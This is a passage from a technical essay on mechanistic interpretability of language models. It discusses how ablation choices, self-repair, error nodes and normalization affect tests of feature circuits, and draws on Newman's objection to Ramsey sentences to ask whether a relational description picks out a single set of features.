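Whether an intervention confirms a description also depends on how the researcher carries it out. The most detailed evidence comes from circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. Researchers test these by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring the share of the model's performance that remains, which is the circuit's faithfulness score. This score differs from mechanistic faithfulness because a circuit can reproduce an output without responding to interventions as the full model does. But measuring either one requires deciding what to put in place of the removed activations.

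Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that appears only once. Its score is

$$100 \times \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $F$ stands for the logits with only the circuit intact and $M$ for those of the full model. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, had reported a score of 87 percent. They had replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names.

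Miller and colleagues varied three parts of this procedure:

- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole components, gave substantially higher scores.
- Inserting activations from a single other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores, although for individual connections the difference wasn't statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit's description called for it, also lowered the scores.

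Some combinations scored above 100 percent, and others scored below zero, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with individual connections and specific positions, had a median well above 100 percent. A score that high means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so it is not a better result.

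Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 percent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives an average of (75 + 200)/2, or 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real data, as well as wide variation between prompts, including a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit doesn't match the model.

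The ablation method also partly determines what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys the information. The connection is therefore part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same kind of ablation that the algorithms used.

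The result of testing a link in a chain also depends on the intervention. Setting $f_1$ to zero tests everything it contributes to $f_2$, while inserting its activation from a similar prompt tests only what differs between the two prompts. If $f_1$ is equally active on both prompts, the second test will show no effect even when the link is strong. Newer software makes such results easier to compare, such as *CircuitKIT* (2026), which combines six diagnostics with matched baselines in a single library.

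A relational description therefore needs a more exact definition of "activates" than "raising one feature raises another." The definition has to specify the replacement value, the layers that the researcher holds fixed, and whether attention can change. For a given threshold for what counts as an effect, the "say _A" feature might have no link to the "DAG" logit at a steering factor of −1 but have one at −5.

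## Why confirmation fails on longer chains

When an intervention doesn't show the effect that a chain predicts, the chain may be wrong, the test may have been unable to detect the effect, or other parts of the model may have compensated for the change. Some of these failures reflect a limit of the test rather than an error in the description. Any of them can happen at any link, which may partly explain why predictions get worse further from the change.

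### Fixed attention

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to the logit of "Sally", but nothing in it explains why the model attended to that word. In small models, this behaviour comes from induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and copy it. The first "Aunt" is therefore essential, but it acts through the attention weights, which the graph treats as constants.

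The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same gap. Asked when World War II ended, the model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to features on the letter B but doesn't show how the model chose 1945 over 1776 and 1865. Further manual analysis found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option, and interventions showed that they are crucial to the answer.

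Suppose a researcher suppresses the "Aunt" features with attention frozen, and the logit of "Sally" hardly changes. The features may still affect the logit through attention, which this test can't detect. If the researcher repeats the test with attention free to change and the logit falls much further than the graph predicts, the description is missing a link.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add such links to the graphs. The query and key behind a head's score are both linear functions of the residual stream if normalization is fixed. With the stream at each position written as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, a constant $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$, the score is

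$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big(\sum_i z_i d_i + b + \varepsilon\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K \Big(\sum_j z'_j d_j + b + \varepsilon'\Big),$$

where the primes mark the earlier position. Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of features, like the attention links that Liu and Deng computed from weights, plus terms for the constants and errors. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head.

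The researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. In a model with 12 heads per layer, an edge that spans five layers has at least $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible routes, because at each layer the information can pass through any one of the 12 heads or stay in the stream. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer and linking only neighbouring layers, so no route contains more than one head. But these links pass through the MLPs' nonlinearities, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. Chains also get longer, since no link can skip a layer.

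For the "Aunt Sally" text, the new graph contains the missing steps. Early heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. Later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from these heads' attention calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

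In another example, the model has to say whether a banana is yellow or, in a second version, whether it is red. The features on "banana" that matter for the answer are largely similar in both versions, but different heads carry their output. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A description that lists only which features activate which others would miss the difference in attention that decides the answer.

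These case studies show that the method can fill important gaps, but they don't measure what share of attention it explains in general. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes still hide how the model computes the "correct answer" features. A head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for all the other positions, and researchers have to find the important competing scores by hand.

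Other methods make the attention links simpler. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys match, and measures how much of an attention score they leave unexplained. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for low-dimensional signals that pass between tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains a model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In one example, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. On average, reaching 90 percent of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. The resulting links are easier to read, but they come from a model that the extra training has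 changed.

### Error nodes

Chains traced backward stop at error nodes, because these have no incoming edges. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a harmful request written with misspellings and random capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the request's tokens are error nodes, so researchers can see the refusal features but can't trace them back to the words that caused them. The dictionary was probably a poor fit for such unusual text, but its errors are substantial on ordinary text too. The largest dictionaries had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

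When a chain stops at an error node, the description has no input endpoint, but this doesn't show that any of the links found so far are wrong.

Reconstruction errors also make predictions less accurate when researchers follow a chain forward. The local replacement model treats these errors as constants, but in the real model an intervention changes the part of later activations that the dictionary can't represent. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this effect over two steps in small Pythia models, a family of open language models. The score was the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. The score was 0.884 when only the predicted changes in the middle layer's features passed to the next step, and 0.053 when the whole predicted change in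 the residual stream did.

After only two steps, the prediction from features alone was almost useless, although the model's response was easy to predict from the full vector. This is evidence against the description being a complete account of the influence, even if each of its links is correct. The loss is probably smaller in graphs built with transcoders, which replace only the MLPs and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. Li used sparse autoencoders that rewrite the whole stream, so everything had to pass through the dictionary.

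### Inactive features

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on the prompt, but a feature's inactivity can be just as important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. Suppose one of these features gets an input of 2 from the question and −5 from the features for a familiar name. The total is −3, so the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. If a researcher ablates the name features, the total rises to 2 and the feature turns on. The model may then decline to answer, which the researcher had no reason to expect from the graph.

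This failure counts against the description, which needs another clause saying that the name features suppress the "can't answer" feature. Such clauses are hard to find because a dictionary has millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. These include features that are off for the known name but on for the unknown one. The researchers also suggest ablating features one at a time and checking which inactive ones turn on.

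Some dictionaries cause a similar problem by design. A TopK sparse autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores as activations, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the graph predicts that the second feature's activation will fall from 3 to 2.8. In fact it falls to zero, because the third feature takes its place with an activation of 2.9.

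Li found that such replacements are common. In five pairs of public TopK autoencoders, ablating one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. For one pair in Pythia-70M, the median error of the usual graph's predictions was 0.739. Li reduced this to 0.121 by adding the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then selecting the top $k$ again.

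However, some of these switches reflect the dictionary more than the model. Li wrote both sets of predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and tested how well they predicted an intervention's effect on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The average error was 0.285 logits for the corrected predictions, 0.146 for the usual ones, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. The features that turned on or off represented a larger change than the model made, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. When one feature replaces another, the dictionary may be using different features to describe almost the same vector. A wrong prediction about such a feature is then a problem with the dictionary, and the model may be doing what the description implies. The test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders, and it left out the change in reconstruction error.

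The selection problem is much smaller with ReLU dictionaries, where a feature's activation rises from zero when it crosses its threshold instead of jumping. In the one ReLU pair Li tested, the usual graph had a median error of 0.075.

### Self-repair

Sometimes the predicted effect occurs, but later components cancel most of it. Suppose a feature adds 2 to a token's logit. When a researcher ablates the feature, later components compensate by adding 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the feature's direct effect. If only a quarter of the effect got through at each of three links in a chain, less than 2 percent would remain at the end.

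*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of compensation in models recalling facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares the direct effect of individual attention heads on the logit with the actual change in the logit when the researchers replaced a head's output. In models of different sizes and families, replacing the output of many later-layer heads changed the logit less than their direct effect predicted, because the rest of the model made up for some, but not all, of the loss.

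*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives newer measurements for the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the name that appears only once. Three attention heads contribute most to writing the correct name, whose logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's. Ablating all three changed this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated, so testing only the main heads would greatly underestimate their contribution. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

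*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes several sources of compensation in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads ablated, other components made up for 0.97 logits of the damage. Of this, 0.51 came from heads and MLPs that increased their support for the answer. The rest came from the final normalization and from heads that normally suppress the token the model is about to predict.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on for compensation to occur. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the effect on the answer. Instead of just ablating these neurons, the researchers varied the strength of their signal, $\lambda$. The signal is normal at $\lambda = 1$, doesn't distinguish true from false at 0, and is that of the opposite answer at −1. Between 1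 and −1, the contribution of a later unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the unit counteracts the main neurons even in the normal run. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 1.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.5 at $\lambda = 0$. This unit would look like a dormant backup, although its relation to the main neurons never changed.

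Of the 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at other strengths within the range fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, but the study mainly covers one task, and the researchers chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also tested the GPT-2 name circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This is compatible with the results of Gong and colleagues, since a unit can have no net effect in the normal run and still respond to the loss of another unit.

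If a unit already opposes the main neurons, a description that includes this negative link can predict the compensation. Without the link, the description is incomplete, and the failed test counts against it. Whether self-repair makes the original link false depends on the relation the description uses. In the example, it is still true that the feature directly adds 2 to the logit, but not that ablating the feature lowers the logit by 2.

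### Interventions outside the normal range

Researchers often respond to a weak effect by making a larger change. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the model's output much. When they added features that were inactive on a prompt, they often used activations well above the usual level. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so a larger change has to make up for the rest. But a feature's activation is never negative on real text, so these tests may put the model into states that no text would produce.

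Even ablation can be a larger change than it seems. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, these correspond to $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, so setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, beyond the value for the false statement. If the activations were 6 and −6 instead, zero would give $\lambda = 0$ and only remove the distinction between the two statements. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond $\lambda = -1$, so a straight line fitted to normal activations would overestimate the responses there.

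Normalization causes another mismatch, because the replacement model keeps the divisor at its original value. Suppose the residual stream has two perpendicular parts, one of length 3 from feature $f_1$ and one of length 4 from everything else, so its total length is 5. Through the normalized stream, $f_1$ contributes 1 to the input of $f_2$ and the other part contributes 2. If the divisor is proportional to the length of the stream, multiplying the activation of $f_1$ by different factors has these effects:

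| Factor | Length of the stream | Input to $f_2$ with a fixed divisor | Input to $f_2$ with the real divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 15.5 | −3 | −1 |

Ablation shortens the stream, so the other part's contribution grows from 2 to 2.5 and offsets half of the effect. Reversing the sign leaves the length unchanged, so the prediction is exact. At a factor of −5, the stream is about three times as long, and every contribution that doesn't come from $f_1$ shrinks to about a third of its normal size. This could turn off features unrelated to $f_1$.

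In these examples, the link from $f_1$ to $f_2$ exists and has the right sign, so the error in the size of the effect counts against the test or the replacement model. Mismatches like these may explain the replacement model's growing errors in magnitude. Normalization may matter less for small interventions. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they examined to normalization.

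### Controls that separate the causes

A researcher who gets a weak or unexpected result can repeat the test with different parts of the model removed or held fixed. Suppose again that a feature adds 2 to a logit, and that a later backup normally adds 1 but adds 2.5 when the feature is missing.

| Intervention | Feature's contribution | Backup's contribution | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
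| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate the feature | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablate the backup | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate the feature and hold the backup at its normal value | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ablating the feature and its backup separately has a total effect of 1.5, but ablating them together has an effect of 3. This difference shows that the backup compensates when only the feature is ablated. Ablating the feature while holding the backup at its normal value gives the feature's own contribution, which is 2. Joint ablation alone would not show this because it also removes the backup's normal contribution.

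To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each of the other heads twice, once with the three main heads intact and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. They scored the ranking by the probability that a known backup ranks above another head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. With the main heads removed, holding the heads they found at their normal outputs sharply reduced the margin between the two names, which confirms that these heads were responsible for much of the repair.

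This method requires a matched baseline, because any large disturbance might make other heads more important. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average score of only 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the main heads. Testing a single feature requires a similar comparison with another feature that matches its activation and decoder vector length.

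Restoring a component can reveal redundancy that removal misses. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues compare redundant components to an OR gate, which stays on as long as one of its inputs is on. If two features can each activate a third, ablating one has little effect, but restoring one in a run where both are off turns the third on. Components that are all necessary form an AND gate, where removing one has a large effect but restoring only one does nothing. Using both tests prevents a researcher from mistaking a redundant link for a missing one.

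Holding later components fixed also helps locate the source of a discrepancy. Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to affect its answer in the "Aunt Sally" example. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating. A researcher could start with attention, normalization and the later MLPs all fixed, then let them respond one at a time. If the effect disappears only when attention can change, attention is probably the cause. Fixing all of them can't confirm a chain by itself, because it leaves little more than the direct effects already in the graph.

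Small interventions can help show whether a test failed because the link was wrong or because the intervention was too large. In Li's experiment on Pythia-70M, the usual graph's median error was 0.739 for full ablation, 0.702 when the activation was reduced by half, and 0.017 when it was reduced by a tenth. The links were therefore accurate for small changes, and most of the error came from features turning on or off. But small interventions can miss inhibition. Weakening the name features by a tenth would raise the input of the "can't answer" feature only from −3 to −2.5, so the "can't answer" feature would stay off. To find that link, a researcher has to weaken the name features gradually until the "can't answer" feature turns on. In this example, that happens when the name features have lost 60 percent of their activation.

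## Whether the endpoints fix a single description

Even if every link in a description passes its tests, a different description might pass them too. The two could match on the tokens and logits but differ on the features in between. Worse, an old objection to describing things by their relations suggests that almost any set of features might fit almost any description.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts but not what the parts or the relations are like. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. By his definition, two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners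 are. For example, four people who each know two of the others have the same structure as four dots on a circle with lines between neighbours.

Logicians count any set of pairs as a relation, so we can give a collection whatever structure we like by listing pairs. For example, we can define a relation $R$ that holds only between a penny and a nickel, the nickel and a dime, and the dime and a quarter. The coins then have the same structure as the chain from "thunder" through $f_1$ and $f_2$ to "lightning". So if we know only that *some* relation arranges four things in this way, we know nothing about them except that there are four.

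The Ramsey sentence for the four-node network avoids this, because it names the two tokens and gives "activates" a fixed meaning. Suppose we replace its two relations with variables as well:

$$\exists X\,\exists Y\,\exists x_1\,\exists x_2\,\big[x_1\neq x_2 \wedge X(\text{thunder},x_1)\wedge X(x_1,x_2)\wedge Y(x_2,\text{lightning})\big].$$

It is then easy to make the sentence true:

1. Pick any two features, such as one that responds to commas and one that responds to French surnames.
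2. Let $X$ contain two pairs, "thunder" with the comma feature and the comma feature with the surname feature.
3. Let $Y$ contain one pair, the surname feature with "lightning".

Every clause is now true, although neither feature has anything to do with storms. We could add the claim that deleting "thunder" from the prompt makes "lightning" less likely, which is false of some models, but anyone can check that claim without looking inside the model. The part of the sentence about features would still require only that the model have at least two of them.

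### The objection as a theorem

In 1985, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman used Newman's argument to criticize Ramsey sentences, warning that the method "threatens to turn the empirical claims of science into mere mathematical truths". Ketland (2004) made the argument exact in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*. He keeps the names of relations among observable things and replaces the names of all other relations, including "mixed" relations between observable and unobservable things, with variables. He proves that the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model whose observable part matches the real world and which contains as many unobservable things as the real world does. A model here is a set of things and relations that satisfies the theory.

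The main step of the proof copies relations from the theory's model onto real things. Suppose someone invents a wiring diagram for a language model with $N$ features. The diagram predicts the right output for every input but otherwise has nothing in common with the real network. Pair off the $N$ invented features with the $N$ real ones in any order, and let $\psi(a)$ be the real partner of invented feature $a$. If $T$ is the relation between linked features in the diagram, define a relation on the real features by

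$$T^* = \{(\psi(a),\psi(b)) : (a,b)\in T\}.$$

The real features satisfy the invented theory under $T^*$ by construction. We can copy the links to tokens and logits in the same way, pairing each token and logit with itself.

Ketland also uses an example from arithmetic to show that Demopoulos and Friedman's condition, which requires only that the theory's observable consequences be true, is slightly too weak. He thinks a real counterexample would presumably depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited text length has finitely many inputs, so the correction probably makes no difference here.

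Ketland's later summary, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), concludes that believing a theory's Ramsey sentence is more or less the same as believing only that the theory is right about what we can observe. For a language model, this would mean that a relational description of its features adds only the number of features to a table of prompts and output probabilities.

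### Replies that restrict the relations

Newman considered the reply that only "real" relations should count. Lewis defended a related idea in the 1980s, arguing that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark genuine similarities. A list of arbitrary pairs such as $T^*$ would not count as natural. But this reply requires knowing which relations are natural, and structure alone can't settle that. Several relations between features also seem natural enough, including virtual weights, total effects and how often two features are active together, so "Some natural relation holds between $f_1$ and $f_2$" could be true because of any of them.

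Another reply restricts the variables to causal relations. Newman anticipated this reply, since he took Russell's basic relation to be "causal continuity" between events. He argued that if this is just a name for whatever relation has the right structure, it adds nothing, and if we know anything more about the relation, we know something that isn't structural. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis answered in 2004 that Russell's theory did say more, since it held that a particular physical relation is causally connected to a relation we perceive and shares its structure. Newman's dilemma is a serious problem for someone who claims to know only structure, but a researcher who describes features has no reason to claim that. On Lewis's view, causal words are among the old terms that a description may use.

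The most direct reply is to keep the names of some relations. John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who defend Ramsey sentences, hold that Newman's objection works only if we ignore the distinction between observational and theoretical terms. Ketland keeps that distinction in his theorem and still reaches Newman's conclusion, but the theorem depends on his decision to replace the mixed relations with variables. He says he had seen no explicit discussion of this choice.

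Naming only the mixed relations would not be enough for long chains. In the four-node network, it would fix the meaning of the links from "thunder" to $f_1$ and from $f_2$ to "lightning". The link from $f_1$ to $f_2$ would still be a variable, and we could satisfy it with the single pair $(f_1,f_2)$. The sentence would then require only that one feature respond to "thunder" and another promote "lightning", and the two features would not need any real connection. The same problem would affect every link between two hidden features in a longer chain.

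Defining "activates" by intervention, as in the original four-node description, blocks this simple form of Newman's objection, because listing pairs can't change what happens in the real model. But it doesn't guarantee that only one set of features fits the description, or that two researchers will start from the same features.

### Different mechanisms with the same endpoints

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. A simple example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One mechanism computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when the first is on and the second is off. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 when either is on.

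| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The endpoints are the same for both, so only evidence from inside the network could show which one it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such evidence is enough to decide. The network they trained to compute XOR has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which makes it small enough for an exhaustive search.

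They first looked for every part of the network that computes XOR by itself and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates by deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1. A reading had to be consistent with how each neuron responds to the neurons before it. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent readings.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, a kind of patching. For example, copying the value of "A or B" from the input (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output from 1 to 0. A match is perfect if copying the corresponding activations has the predicted effect in every case. They found 159 perfect matches that they could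 not extend any further, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms grew from 8 to 3,700. The true number of readings is higher, because these searches skipped circuits that included most of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

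These numbers are alarming, but the problem is smaller for relational descriptions. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so many different readings agree on all of them. A language model's inputs are far more varied, so a wrong description has more chances to fail. Each reading also reduces an activation to 0 or 1, using a threshold chosen to suit that reading. A description with measured link strengths leaves less room for such choices. Still, two different algorithms matched perfectly, so passing an intervention test doesn't make an explanation unique, even when the test covers every case.

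Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness is necessary. One can accept several explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, they note, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. They doubt that a preference for simplicity would decide between explanations, since it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. On Lewis's account, though, a feature's name would refer to nothing if several candidates fit equally well.

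### Alignments that fit anything

The number of explanations also depends on how freely a researcher may translate between activations and the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study what happens when the translation can be any reversible function. For an interchange intervention, they translate a layer's activations into new variables, exchange some of these with values from another run, and translate back:

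$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h))\big).$$

They prove that, with no limit on $\phi$, every algorithm for a task passes the test perfectly in every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

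These assumptions let $\phi$ work like a lookup table. Because each input has its own activations, $\phi$ can map them to whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have for that input. After the exchange, $\phi^{-1}$ can produce activations that lead to the required answer, because such activations always exist. Newman made a structure fit by choosing a relation to suit it, and the researcher similarly chooses a translation.

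Sutter and colleagues then trained such translations on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the same task as for the GPT-2 name circuit. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a complex enough translation, the algorithm matched the models almost perfectly even when their weights were random. A model with random weights can't do the task, so most of the match must have come from the translation.

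Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, the match improved during training along with the model's accuracy, and came close to perfect only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model.

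Sparse dictionaries are much more limited than an unrestricted $\phi$, since each feature reads only one direction and training doesn't reward agreement with anyone's hypothesis about the features' roles. A researcher who fixes the dictionary, then writes the description and tests it on new tokens, has little room for this kind of trick. But the restriction assumes that the model represents information along directions. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them to favour that assumption in this case, but that they can't justify it formally.

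### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even with this restriction, researchers have to choose a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a large enough sparse autoencoder would settle the choice by finding the model's own units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further.

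To test completeness, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, mainly in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. If adding a feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, the feature contained information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. Features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no counterpart in a dictionary with 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

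The other features in larger dictionaries were mostly new versions of old ones. Some were narrower, and others seemed to combine several features into one. Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, but a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per input. Training rewards sparsity, so a larger dictionary may learn the nine combined features instead.

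To test whether real features are combinations of more basic directions, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It described each vector with about four of 2,304 such directions. The directions for an Albert Einstein feature included ones for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the basic directions, a language model picked the right feature out of five in 73 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The basic directions were also similar to features in dictionaries of comparable size.

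This changes the links in a relational description. If the decoder vector for "blue square" is the sum of those for "blue" and "square", its virtual weight to any later feature $j$ is

$$(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})\cdot w_j = V_{\text{blue},j} + V_{\text{square},j}.$$

If the virtual weights are 0.6 from "blue" and −0.2 from "square", a researcher with the larger dictionary would find a single link of 0.4. Both descriptions would be correct, and one could calculate the outgoing links in one from those in the other. Incoming links cannot be added this way, because the "blue square" feature has to stay off when only one of the two properties is present. With real features, adding up the links of the basic directions could also miss a lot, because those directions explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors.

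Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied sparse autoencoders in only two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and did not test transcoders or the largest dictionaries. In those models, though, training a bigger dictionary did not remove the need to choose a size. A claim that only one set of features fits a description can therefore apply only within one dictionary.

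### Features with identical links

Relations don't always distinguish two features, even within one dictionary. Suppose the four-node network contains another feature, $g$. The token "thunder" activates $g$ as strongly as it activates $f_1$, and $g$ activates $f_2$ as strongly as $f_1$ does. The pairs $(f_1,f_2)$ and $(g,f_2)$ then both fit the description, and adding clauses won't help, because $g$ has every link that $f_1$ has. Ramsey's sentence is still true because it requires only that some pair fits, but Lewis's definition fails because it requires a "one and only" pair.

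The general rule is about rearrangements. Let $w(a,b)$ be the strength of the link from $a$ to $b$, and let $\pi$ rearrange the features while leaving every token and logit in place. If

$$w(\pi(a),\pi(b)) = w(a,b)$$

for all $a$ and $b$, no description by links can distinguish a feature from the one that takes its place. This can happen even when two features have different neighbours. Imagine two parallel chains of equal strength from "thunder" to "lightning", one through $f_1$ and $f_2$ and the other through $g_1$ and $g_2$. Only $f_1$ activates $f_2$, but this doesn't single out $f_1$, because we can exchange both pairs at once.

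If no rearrangement of the features preserves all the links, a complete list of the links identifies every feature uniquely. The endpoints matter because they are fixed. If the tokens and logits weren't named, a rearrangement could also swap "thunder" with "sunny", and more features would become indistinguishable.

Exactly identical links are unlikely among real features, and when they occur they may be harmless. Suppose $f$ and $g$ are in the same layer and have the same virtual weight to every later feature $j$. Then

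$$(d_f - d_g)\cdot w_j = 0 \quad\text{for every } j.$$

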